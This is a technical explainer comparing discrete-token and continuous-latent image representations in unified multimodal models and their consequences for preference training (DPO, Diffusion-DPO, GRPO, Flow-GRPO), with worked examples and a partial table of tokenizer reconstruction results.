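# Discrete and continuous image representations in unified multimodal models, and what each means for preference training

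## Two ways to represent an image inside a model that also handles text

A unified multimodal model, or unified model, is a single AI model that both answers questions about images and generates images from a written prompt. For a long time, different kinds of system did these two jobs. Image-reading models grew out of large language models, which write text one piece at a time. Image-generating models mostly used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical unified model as encoders for the different kinds of input, a shared backbone that combines their outputs, and decoders that produce text or pictures. Interest in unified models jumped in March 2025, when OpenAI showed image generation built into GPT-4o.

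Text fits into this scheme easily because it consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each entry in the vocabulary and picks one. Images have no ready-made vocabulary. A picture of 384 by 384 pixels consists of 442,368 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and most of these values are close to those of neighbouring pixels. Most current systems therefore compress the picture first with a network called the tokenizer, and use a second network, the decoder, to turn the compressed version back into pixels.

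The designer chooses what form the compressed image takes. It can be a sequence of whole numbers, each pointing to an entry in a fixed list of vectors, so that the image becomes something like a text with its own vocabulary. Or it can stay a grid of real numbers, with no list. This choice only has to cover the images that a model produces. According to *Compression Tells Intelligence* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), continuous features are the norm for images that a model reads, and learned vocabularies matter mainly for generation.

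### From pixels to 576 tokens

Janus-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is split in just this way. It reads pictures through an encoder that outputs continuous features, and it generates pictures as discrete image tokens. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Janus-Pro*, took the tokenizer for the generating side from an earlier image generator, LlamaGen, which Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) document in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*. Its central operation is vector quantisation (VQ), which replaces each vector of real numbers by the nearest vector in a fixed list. That list is the codebook. An image of 384 by 384 pixels goes through four stages:

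1. The encoder, a convolutional network, shrinks the picture by a factor of 16 in each direction. This leaves a grid of 24 by 24 positions, 576 in all, with a vector of 8 real numbers at each. One position corresponds roughly to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. The tokenizer compares each of the 576 vectors with all 16,384 vectors in the codebook and finds the nearest.
3. It keeps only the index of that nearest vector, a whole number that identifies one of the 16,384 entries. This index is the discrete image token. Read row by row, the grid becomes a sequence of 576 tokens.
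4. To get a picture back, the decoder looks up the vector behind each index, lays the vectors out in the 24 by 24 grid again and computes pixels from them.

*Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for the second stage as k* = argminₖ ‖z − cₖ‖, which selects the index of the codebook vector cₖ closest to the encoder's vector z. Suppose the codebook held only three vectors, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An encoder output of (0.9, 0.2) is closest to the second, so its token is 2. An output of (0.8, 0.1) also becomes token 2, so no decoder can recover the difference between them from the token.

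Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder together to reduce the difference between original pictures and their reconstructions. Rounding makes this difficult because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the index unchanged, which gives no signal for adjusting the encoder. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, copies the correction signal from the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output, as though no rounding had taken place. Many codebook entries can also go unused. When Sun and colleagues tried codebook vectors of 256 numbers, their tokenizer used 0.29% of the entries; with vectors of 8 numbers, it used 97%.

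Since 16,384 is 2 to the power of 14, one token carries at most 14 bits, and the whole image at most 8,064 bits, or about one kilobyte. The raw pixels take up more than 400 times as much. A finer grid can preserve more information, but the language model then has to produce a much longer sequence. *Emu3* (2024) describes a unified model of the same name that shrinks images by a factor of 8 in each direction instead of 16 and has a codebook of 32,768 vectors, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens.

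### The same image as real numbers

A continuous latent skips the second and third stages. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes one example, Qwen-Image, an image model from Alibaba's Qwen Team. The model's tokenizer is a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder that passes real numbers to a decoder. The encoder shrinks the picture by a factor of 8 in each direction and outputs 16 numbers at each position. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, that makes 64 × 64 × 16, or 65,536 numbers, which the decoder receives unchanged. Some information is still lost, because the original pixels amounted to twelve times as many numbers. But because there is no codebook, two slightly different encoder outputs stay different.

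StepFun's model *NextStep-1* (NextStep-Team, 2025) allows a closer comparison with Janus-Pro. It also shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and keeps 16 numbers per position. It then rescales each of the 16 channels to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and adds a random amount of noise to make the tokenizer more robust. Finally, it folds each 2 by 2 block of positions into one unit. Each unit covers 16 by 16 pixels, as in Janus-Pro, so a 384 by 384 image would again give 576 units. However, each NextStep-1 unit holds 64 real numbers, whereas a Janus-Pro unit holds one index out of 16,384.

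The added noise suggests a practical weakness of real numbers. A model that generates them will always get them slightly wrong, and the decoder has to tolerate the errors. A codebook avoids this kind of error because every vector that reaches the decoder is an exact copy of a codebook entry, though it may be the wrong entry. However, a language model can't list a probability for every possible set of 64 real numbers, so it needs another way to generate them. The NextStep-Team accepted that complication partly to avoid quantisation loss. Sun and colleagues had argued a year earlier that discrete tokens no longer limit reconstruction. The comparison of Chameleon and Transfusion returns to this disagreement.

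### One piece after another, or all at once

Whatever the tokenizer produces, a second model has to learn to generate it from a prompt. In autoregressive generation the pieces of the image come one after another, and each depends on those before it. Janus-Pro computes a probability for each of the 16,384 possible first tokens, picks one, adds it to the prompt, does the same for the second token, and continues until it has all 576. The probability of a complete image is the product of the steps:

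p(image | prompt) = p(v₁ | prompt) × p(v₂ | v₁, prompt) × … × p(v₅₇₆ | v₁ … v₅₇₅, prompt)

Here v₁ to v₅₇₆ are the tokens. Much of the appeal is that language models work the same way. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes image generation as predicting discrete tokens, close to how the model already handles understanding. Generation is slow, though, since 576 tokens normally require 576 passes through the network, and Emu3's images take thousands. Sun and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed by running LlamaGen on serving software written for language models, and report a speed-up of 326% to 414%.

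In diffusion training, developers add noise to the latents of real images, and the network learns to remove it. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and refines all positions in parallel over several steps. Flow matching is a closely related method in which the network learns which direction leads from noise to a finished image. In Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter diffusion network generates the continuous latent, guided by a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which processes the prompt.

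It would be natural to conclude that discrete tokens go with autoregressive generation and continuous latents with diffusion. Often they do, but each form also works with the other manner of generation:

| | Autoregressive generation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete image tokens | Janus-Pro, Emu3 | MMaDA |
| Continuous latents | NextStep-1 | Qwen-Image |

*MMaDA* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, each an index into a codebook of 8,192 vectors. It learns from masked tokens rather than noisy ones, because a small change to an index doesn't produce a similar token. Training masks some of the tokens in a sequence, and the model learns to predict all the missing ones at once. To generate an image, it starts with every image token masked, fills them in, masks some of them again and repeats. It handles text in a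 similar way, with the same training objective.

NextStep-1 is the reverse case. A language model with 14 billion parameters works through the image one patch at a time. For each patch, a flow-matching network with 157 million parameters, guided by the language model's internal state, turns noise into the 64 numbers that represent the patch. Each step therefore contains a diffusion-like process, but the order across the image is autoregressive.

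Qwen-Image's developers present it as an image generation model. They kept the weights of Qwen2.5-VL frozen, so image understanding and generation remain in two separate but connected networks. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) still counts it as a unified model with "shallow fusion", though a stricter definition would leave it out. The distinction matters less for preference training, where the parts that need testing are the continuous latent and the diffusion process, and Qwen-Image has both. Its successor keeps this layout, with a frozen Qwen3-VL, a VAE and a diffusion network, according to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

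Neither form has replaced the other so far. In October 2026, *DiFuse* (2026) listed Janus-Pro and Emu3 as token-based autoregressive models, MMaDA as a diffusion-centred model, and other models as hybrids that combine autoregression with diffusion.

### Preference training, and how to tell whether it worked

A model that has learned to imitate its training pictures doesn't necessarily produce pictures people like. Preference training starts from such a model and shifts it towards images that people, or an automatic judge, rate more highly. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of images for the same prompt, where the judge preferred one (the chosen image) to the other (the rejected image). It makes the chosen image more probable relative to the rejected one. Another method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model generate several images for a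 prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The formulas for both are in the next section.

The automatic judge is usually a reward model, a network that scores an image given its prompt. Developers typically train it on many human choices between images, so that the score predicts which image people would pick. Emu3's developers had people score the images for their preference pairs, whereas the NextStep-Team used a reward model, ImageReward.

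To find out whether the training helped, researchers rely on a handful of measures:

- GenEval tests whether an image contains what a short prompt asks for, with the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- T2I-CompBench tests whether properties such as colour, shape and texture end up on the objects that the prompt assigns them to.
- DPG-Bench tests how faithfully a model follows long, detailed prompts, of which it has 1,065, on a scale from 0 to 100.
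- CLIPScore is the similarity between an image and its prompt according to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts in a common space; Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, multiply the cosine similarity by 100.
- HPS, the Human Preference Score, is the output of a reward model that estimates how much people would like an image.

Most of these measure how well an image follows the prompt. That limits their use for judging holistic qualities, such as composition or plausible anatomy, which belong to the whole image and can't be seen in any single patch. A picture of three red cups can get full marks on GenEval even if the table beneath them has legs at impossible angles. HPS probably comes closest to measuring holistic quality, because people who compare two pictures react to the whole of each, but a single score doesn't show what they reacted to.

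### The claim about holistic quality

Rao and Rachuri trained Janus-Pro on preference pairs with DPO and found no improvement in its images. Their explanation, which is the disputed claim, is that "VQ tokenization prevents DPO from extracting preference signal for generation." They argue that the quality of an image is global and emerges from the interaction of all 576 tokens, while DPO works with a probability that splits into one factor per token and so cannot capture a holistic signal. To get around this, they suggest either continuous representations or on-policy training, in which the model learns from images it has just generated.

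Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the entire image. Raising that probability for a well-composed picture should be possible in principle, but only experiments can show whether it happens with realistic amounts of data.

The claim can also be read broadly, as saying that discrete tokens stop any kind of preference training from improving holistic quality, or narrowly, as covering only DPO on a fixed set of pairs in autoregressive models with a codebook. Rao and Rachuri are closer to the narrow reading when they discuss limitations. They call tokenization a "likely" bottleneck, note that they studied a single model family with a few hundred pairs at most, and leave open whether masked diffusion models such as MMaDA have the same problem. Janus-Pro is both discrete and autoregressive, so a failure there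 can't by itself show whether the cause is the discrete tokens, the autoregressive generation, or the training data.

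## How a preference between two images becomes a training signal

A preference pair carries very little information. Someone looks at two images for the same prompt and marks one as better, without recording whether the composition, a hand or the colour of the sky decided the choice. Training has to convert that mark into changes to a network that produces an image in hundreds of pieces or dozens of steps. If Rao and Rachuri are right that discrete tokens hide holistic quality from preference training, the problem must arise in this conversion.

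### From a choice to a loss function

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO for language models. Until then, developers mostly trained a reward model on human choices and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO aims at the same optimum but needs no separate reward model. The derivation works the same way for images:

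1. Assume that every image has a hidden score r, and that people's choices depend on the difference between two scores. The probability that someone prefers image A to image B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Look for the model that earns the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best model turns out to be p\*(image | prompt) = p_ref(image | prompt) × exp(r / β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.
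3. Rearrange this to express the score through the model: r = β log(p\* / p_ref) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible image, and Janus-Pro's tokens allow 16,384⁵⁷⁶ of them.
4. Insert this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both images belong to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels.

What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to reduce, and it contains only quantities that a computer can calculate:

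loss = −log σ(β × M)

M = log [p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)] − log [p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)]

Here p is the model being trained, and M is the preference margin, which is the increase in the chosen image's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected image's.

At the start the model and the reference model are identical. M is therefore zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, whatever the images look like. Each training step then moves the network's weights in the direction

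β × (1 − σ(βM)) × [∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected)]

where ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise the quantity after it fastest. The factor in front of the brackets is one number for the whole pair. It equals β/2 at the start and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. So a loss of 0.693 doesn't mean that a pair has nothing to teach. It means that training has not yet separated the two images, which could be because the pairs are uninformative or because the weights have hardly moved. Rao and Rachuri's loss ended at 0.691, and that figure alone can't settle which it was.

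The derivation doesn't require the score to be a sum of scores for parts of the image. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the ratio p / p_ref can represent any score for a complete output, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect choices.

### Adding up 576 small changes

For an autoregressive model with discrete tokens, p(image | prompt) is the product given earlier, with one factor per token. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

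log p(image | prompt) = log p(v₁ | prompt) + log p(v₂ | v₁, prompt) + … + log p(v₅₇₆ | v₁ … v₅₇₅, prompt)

The sum is exact. For an existing image, the tokenizer turns the image into tokens, and the network then processes the whole sequence in a single pass and outputs the probability it assigns to each token. A preference pair needs four such sums, one for each image under each of the two models.

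Take β = 0.1, which is the value Rao and Rachuri used. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each of the 576 tokens in the chosen image by 0.01, and lowers that of each token in the rejected image by 0.01. A token that had a probability of 2.00% in the chosen image now has 2.02%. Nobody looking at that token would notice, but the totals are substantial:

- The log-probability of the chosen image rises by 576 × 0.01 = 5.76, which makes the image about 317 times as probable as before.
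- The log-probability of the rejected image falls by 5.76.
- The margin M is 5.76 + 5.76 = 11.52, and β × M is 1.152.
- σ(1.152) is 0.760, so the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.275.

The changes add up only because they all go in the right direction. If each of the 1,152 changes had a random sign, they would mostly cancel. The margin would typically be about 0.34, positive or negative, and the loss would stay within about 0.02 of its starting value. The example shows that differences far too small to see in any one token can affect the loss. It doesn't show whether a few hundred pairs are enough for a network to find changes that add up in this way and carry over to new prompts.

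### A sum of terms can still describe the whole

Rao and Rachuri's objection to a loss with one term per token is wrong because the model doesn't draw each token independently. A two-token image is enough to show why this dependence matters.

Suppose a picture consists of two tokens, each either red or blue, and people prefer pictures whose tokens match. Neither colour is better, so quality depends only on the combination. The reference model gives each of the four possible pictures a probability of 25%. After preference training, the model still picks red or blue with equal probability for the first token, but gives the second token a 90% chance of matching it. Each matching picture now has a probability of 45%, and each mismatched one 5%. The margin between red-red and red-blue is log(0.45/0.25) − log(0.05/0.25), or about 2.2. All of this margin comes from the second token, whose probability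 depends on the first.

If the tokens were independent, the product of the probabilities of red-red and blue-blue would always equal that of red-blue and blue-red, so a model could never make both matching pictures more probable than both mismatched ones. The chain rule can express any distribution over token sequences, including one that makes the fourth leg of a table improbable when its angle doesn't fit the other three.

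Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the individual terms mean. They rederived DPO with each token as a separate decision. When the score arrives only at the end, the optimal model satisfies

β log [p\*(vₜ | v₁ … vₜ₋₁) / p_ref(vₜ | v₁ … vₜ₋₁)] = V(v₁ … vₜ) − V(v₁ … vₜ₋₁)

V is the value of an unfinished output, a kind of average of the scores of all its possible completions, with extra weight on high scores. Once the output is complete, the actual score replaces V. Each token's term is how much that token changed the value of the output. When the terms are added, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final score minus the value of the prompt alone. A single judgement of the whole image can therefore be divided exactly among its tokens.

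This is a statement about the optimum, though, and Rafailov and colleagues were writing about language models. To reach that optimum with images, a network would have to learn how an early token affects the picture hundreds of tokens later. This gets harder as the sequence gets longer and the quality being judged gets subtler, and the difficulty may well explain some failures. But the formula doesn't rule out learning these effects, and more or better data might make it possible.

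### Diffusion-DPO: comparing errors instead of probabilities

A model that generates continuous latents with diffusion or flow matching has no token probabilities to combine. Computing the exact probability density of an image requires tracking how much the movement from noise to image stretches or squeezes the space around the latent along the entire path. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge et al., 2025) calls this computationally prohibitive.

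Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced, gets around the problem by first applying the DPO loss to the complete path from noise to image rather than to the image alone, because the probability of a path is a product of steps. Finding the paths that led to a given image is difficult, so the method substitutes paths made by adding noise to the finished image, which are easy to produce, as *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains. It then uses Jensen's inequality to replace the loss for a whole path with an upper bound that needs only one randomly chosen noise level at a time. At a single noise level, the log-probabilities reduce to squared prediction errors.

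The documentation of a training library, VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), gives the result for flow-matching models. With x₀ for the clean latent, ε for random noise and s for the noise level between 0 and 1, training does the following:

1. Mix the latent with noise: xₛ = (1 − s) x₀ + s ε. Both images of the pair get the same noise and the same noise level.
2. Let the model predict the velocity (the direction between image and noise) from xₛ and the prompt. The correct answer is ε − x₀.
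3. Compute the model's squared error and subtract the squared error of the reference model. Call the difference D. A negative D means that training has made the model better at denoising this image.
4. Calculate the loss as −log σ(−(β/2) × [D(chosen) − D(rejected)]).

Suppose the error on the chosen image has fallen by 0.01 and the error on the rejected one has risen by 0.01. With β = 100, which the library uses to train Qwen-Image to render text, the expression inside σ is 50 × 0.02 = 1, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313. With β = 0.1, the loss would stay at 0.693 to three decimal places. The library's default is 2,000. These values are much larger than those for tokens because the two kinds of β multiply different quantities. In the original derivation, as *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) gives it, the number of denoising steps and a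 weight for the noise level also multiply the errors. Libraries can combine these factors with β into one large constant.

The squared error in step 3 is a sum with one term for each number in the latent, or 65,536 terms for a Qwen-Image picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Neither this loss nor the token loss has a term for composition or anatomy. The loss can reflect holistic quality only because each predicted number depends on the entire noisy latent, just as each token prediction depends on all earlier tokens. If summing local terms were enough to prevent a token model from learning holistic preferences, it would prevent this model from learning them too.

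### GRPO on tokens: one score for every token

DPO's pairs often come from a fixed collection, whereas GRPO scores images that the model has just generated. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a language model on mathematical problems. The training signal is the advantage A, which shows how far a picture's score R lies above or below the average of its group:

A = (R − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

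If a group of four pictures has the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.224. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then increases the following quantity, averaged over all tokens of all pictures in the group:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A) − β × drift

ρ is the probability that the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability at the time it generated the picture. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c. In a good picture, once a token has become more probable by the fraction c, there is nothing to gain from pushing it further, and this prevents one lucky picture from changing the model too much. The drift term again penalises distance from a reference model.

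In the standard version, the advantage A is the same for every token in a picture. All 576 tokens of the best image get 1.34, including those for a patch of empty sky that had nothing to do with its high score. This is crude, but it can work for a quality of the whole picture. In the red and blue example, if the group contains each of the four pictures once, and matching pictures score 1 and the others 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. Red as the first token occurs once in a matching picture and once in a mismatched one, so its two signals cancel. Red after red gets only +1, and blue after red gets only −1. Training therefore changes only how the second token depends on the first.

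Real groups are never this balanced. A patch of sky may happen to appear in the better pictures, and training will reinforce it, even though it didn't make them better, until other groups cancel the effect. Larger groups reduce this problem, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs for each question. It also tried a finer-grained method, in which a second kind of reward model scores every step of a mathematical argument and each token receives the sum of the scores that follow it. This method is harder to apply to a picture generated row by row, because someone would have to judge the top third of the image without knowing the rest.

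### Flow-GRPO: adding randomness to get probabilities

GRPO needs varied outputs to compare and a probability for each step, which it uses to compute ρ. An ordinary flow-matching model lacks both because its usual sampler is deterministic. Once the sampler has drawn the initial noise, that noise determines every later step, so there are no alternatives to assign probabilities to.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding fresh noise at every step. They treat denoising as a series of decisions. The current situation consists of the prompt, the time t and the noisy latent xₜ, and the decision is the next, slightly cleaner latent. Time runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished latent), so the time step Δt is negative. The new rule is

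next latent = m + σₜ √|Δt| × ε

m = xₜ + [v + (σₜ² / 2t)(xₜ + (1 − t) v)] Δt

where v is the velocity predicted by the network, ε is random noise and σₜ sets how much of it goes in. The first term in the square brackets is the ordinary step. The second is a correction that offsets the added noise. With the correction, the random sampler produces the same distribution of latents at every noise level as the deterministic one, a property that *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) traces to the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution changes over time. Individual images come out differently, but the overall mix stays the same. In the deterministic sampler all variety comes from the initial noise, as *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) points out, whereas the random one adds variety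 along the way.

Since the added noise is Gaussian, the next latent follows a bell curve around m, and its log-probability is simple to compute:

log p(next | xₜ, prompt) = −‖next − m‖² / (2σₜ² |Δt|) + constant

The ratio ρ follows from this formula with the old and the new network. From there the GRPO objective is the same as for tokens, with denoising steps in place of tokens:

| | Discrete tokens | Flow matching |
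|---|---|---|
| What the model has so far | The prompt and all earlier tokens | The prompt and a noisy version of the whole latent |
| One decision | The next token | A slightly cleaner latent |
| Probability of a decision | One value per codebook entry | A bell curve around the predicted latent |
| Decisions per image in training | 576 in Janus-Pro | 10 in Flow-GRPO |
| Advantage | The same for every token | The same for every step |

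Liu and colleagues used only 10 sampling steps in training and the usual 40 in testing. Using fewer steps makes each one longer, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that, with a common deterministic sampler, long steps can stray far from the true path and degrade the image. Flow-GRPO's training images are lower in quality, but they were still good enough for ranking, since this method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%.

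The bell curve also matters to the dispute about factored losses, because it makes a single denoising step more fully factored than a sequence of tokens. The curve has the same width in all directions, so given xₜ, each number in the next latent varies independently of the others. The probability of the step is therefore a product over the latent's entries, without the conditioning that links tokens to one another. The entries can influence each other only through the next step, when the network takes all of them as input.

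### Which steps deserve the credit

A Flow-GRPO path has far fewer decisions than a token sequence, but it also gives each decision equal credit. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, regard this as a serious weakness. Early denoising steps settle the overall structure and late ones refine details, so if an image has good composition but ugly textures, the early steps should earn credit and the late ones should lose it.

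Researchers have proposed several remedies. DenseGRPO uses the fact that a flow-matching network can estimate the finished image directly from any noisy latent. It makes this estimate after every step, has the reward model score it, and credits the step with the change in score. On PickScore, a reward model trained on human comparisons, DenseGRPO reached 23.1, against 22.5 for ordinary Flow-GRPO. TreeGRPO instead lets a path branch partway through and compares the images at the ends of the branches. Since the branches share everything before the fork, any difference in score must come from what happened after it. The survey reports that TreeGRPO trains 2.4 times as fast as the baseline. A third method, G²RPO, adds noise at one randomly chosen step and keeps the others deterministic, so differences in score can be attributed to that step.

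Branching would also work for tokens. One could keep the first 300 tokens of an image, complete it in several ways and compare the results. But a half-finished image is easier to score in a diffusion model, which has a blurred version of the whole image halfway through denoising. After 288 tokens, Janus-Pro has fixed the upper half of an image and generated none of the lower half. Holistic qualities such as composition are therefore already visible in the diffusion model's image and can still be corrected, whereas a row-by-row token model must fix the top before it generates the bottom. This advantage comes from the order of generation rather than from continuous representation. MMaDA also uses discrete tokens, but it fills them in across the whole image. Some tokenizers also abandon the row-by-row order, including Selftok, which is discussed later.

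### Exact and approximate probabilities

The discrete form gives a better training signal in one respect, because DPO on tokens uses the exact log-probability of the complete token sequence. Diffusion-DPO uses an estimate from one noise level at a time. It substitutes paths from the forward noising process for the model's own denoising paths, and it minimizes an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself.

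The approximation is less safe for rejected images than for chosen ones. McAllister and colleagues explain that, with suitable weighting, a lower denoising error means a higher lower bound on the image's log-probability. Training lowers the error for a chosen image, which raises the bound and pushes the probability up. For a rejected image, training raises the error and lowers the bound, but the probability may not fall. A token model doesn't have this problem because its loss uses the probability directly.

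Flow-GRPO falls in between. It computes the exact probability of each step of the random sampler, but not the total probability of all the paths that can end in the same image. McAllister and colleagues also object that it multiplies the number of decisions by the number of denoising steps, typically 10 to 50, and only works with random samplers. Their alternative leaves the sampler unchanged and replaces ρ with exp(old denoising error − new denoising error), so it relies on the bound again. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still presents Flow-GRPO's random sampler and a method based on denoising errors as alternatives, so neither has displaced the other.

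### Whether the reward can reach back from the pixels

So far this section has treated the reward as a single number, but a reward model is a neural network, so it can also provide a gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to raise the score. In a continuous model, the gradient can pass from the pixels back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the model's weights, because a small change at any stage causes a small change at the next. Euphonium, a method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, adds a reward model's gradient directly to the movement at each denoising step, and training for video generation converged 1.66 times as fast.

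With discrete tokens, a gradient can't pass through the step where the model picks a token. If the probability of token 812 rises from 30% to 31%, the model will usually pick the same token as before, and the pixels won't change. Rafailov and colleagues say this is why developers of language models turned to reinforcement learning. Methods such as the straight-through estimator, which is used to train tokenizers, can only approximate a gradient through this step.

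Discrete tokens rule out, or at least hamper, methods that train the model on the reward's gradient. DPO and GRPO don't use that gradient. They need only a ranking or a score, plus the probabilities of the model's own decisions. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its 729 discrete tokens per image, even though a separate, frozen diffusion model produces the pixels that the reward function scores. Many useful rewards also have no gradient. Flow-GRPO's reward for counting, for instance, compares the number of objects that a detector finds in the image with the number in the prompt.

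## Chameleon and Transfusion: what is lost when an image becomes discrete tokens

Meta built both Chameleon and Transfusion in 2024. Chameleon is a language model trained on a mix of text and image tokens, with every image converted into discrete tokens. Transfusion also uses a single network for text and images, but it keeps images as continuous latents. Its developers trained their own versions of Chameleon as well, which allowed a comparison at equal size and compute. Both models are now old, but people still cite the comparison as evidence against discrete tokens.

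*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2024) compresses a 256 by 256 pixel image to a 32 by 32 grid with 8 real numbers at each position. Each 2 by 2 block of the grid becomes a patch, and the resulting 256 patches are placed in the text between two marker tokens. The network generates text autoregressively and images by diffusion, and every patch can attend to every other patch of the same image. Training minimises the text loss plus five times the diffusion loss. At inference, the model generates text until it produces the opening marker, denoises a full set of patches over 250 steps, and then returns to generating text.

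### The controlled comparison

Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds of model at five sizes, from 0.16 billion to 7 billion parameters. The training data came to 500 billion tokens or patches, half text and half images. The two image tokenizers had the same architecture, data and compute, and differed only in Chameleon's quantisation layer, with its codebook of 16,384 vectors, and the loss that goes with it. The largest models scored as follows:

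| Measure | Transfusion | Chameleon | Share of Chameleon's compute that Transfusion needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 2.9% |
| CLIP score (higher is better) | 25.5 | 24.3 | 31.9% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 48.9% |

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, so it reflects how realistic the generated images look. Transfusion's advantage in compute was far larger on FID than on the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. One would expect this difference if the tokens mainly lose visual detail.

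But rounding to a codebook doesn't explain the whole gap. The text row already suggests this, because both models handle text in the same way and Chameleon still did worse. In experiments with models of 0.76 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues found that about half of Chameleon's deficit on text came from changes to the architecture that kept its training stable, and the rest came from training on image tokens.

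The image scores also reflect several other differences between the models. Transfusion denoises all patches together, whereas Chameleon produces tokens in sequence. When Zhou and colleagues stopped Transfusion's patches from attending to later patches, its FID rose from 20.3 to 61.3, a change three times as large as the gap in the table. This test was again at 0.76 billion parameters, and the effect almost vanished with convolutional layers around the transformer. Transfusion should also have trained on about four times as many images for the same number of tokens, because it covers an image with 256 patches, while Chameleon uses a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens. However, both models used Chameleon's guidance strength, which put Transfusion at a disadvantage because it was not the best value for that model.

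The experiment showed that one complete recipe beat another in 2024. Examining the tokenizer without the generator helps show how much of that advantage came from the codebook.

### Counting bits

Janus-Pro's 576 tokens hold at most 8,064 bits. A typical continuous latent for the same 384 by 384 picture has 48 by 48 positions with 16 numbers each, or 36,864 real numbers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling*, put both on one scale:

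discrete budget = positions × log₂(codebook size), with the logarithm rounded up

continuous budget = positions × numbers per position × 16

The calculation uses 16 bits per number because that is how training usually stores them. By this count the continuous latent has 589,824 bits, 73 times as many as the tokens. In the Chameleon comparison the ratio was about 9, with 131,072 bits for the latent and 14,336 for the tokens.

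Yu and colleagues call this budget nominal because the decoder may be able to use much less information. A discrete token carries 14 bits only if the tokenizer uses all 16,384 entries equally often. If the tokenizer used only 0.29% of them, the share in the failed variant that Sun and colleagues tried, it would use about 48 entries, and each token would carry less than 6 bits.

Most of the 16 bits for each number in a continuous latent describe tiny differences that may not affect the decoder's output. Training also pushes the latents towards a simple distribution, and some developers deliberately add noise, as with NextStep-1. If the numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel allows at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01), or 3.3 bits per number. That gives about 123,000 bits for the whole latent, which is 15 times the token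 budget instead of 73 times.

The count also doesn't show which information survives. A kilobyte could encode the layout of a street and leave out the shop signs, or the reverse.

### What reconstruction tests find

A more direct test is to pass a real image through the tokenizer and decoder, with no generation in between, and compare the result with the original. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, did this with 6,000 images that contain text and several thousand photographs with faces. For text, they had a recognition program read each word again and counted it as correct only if every character matched, including capitals. For faces, they measured how similar a face recognition network found the two versions. These are the results at 256 by 256 pixels:

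| Tokenizer | Form | Pixels per grid position | Words read correctly | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Discrete | 16 × 16 | 2.9% | 0.18 |
| LlamaGen (used in Janus-Pro) | Discrete | 16 × 16 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| LlamaGen, finer grid | Discrete | 8 × 8 | 29.4% | 0.40 |
| UniTok | Discrete, several codebooks | 16 × 16 | 44.6% | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Continuous | 8 × 8 | 34.2% | 0.42 |
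| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Continuous | 8 × 8 | 67.0% | 0.70 |
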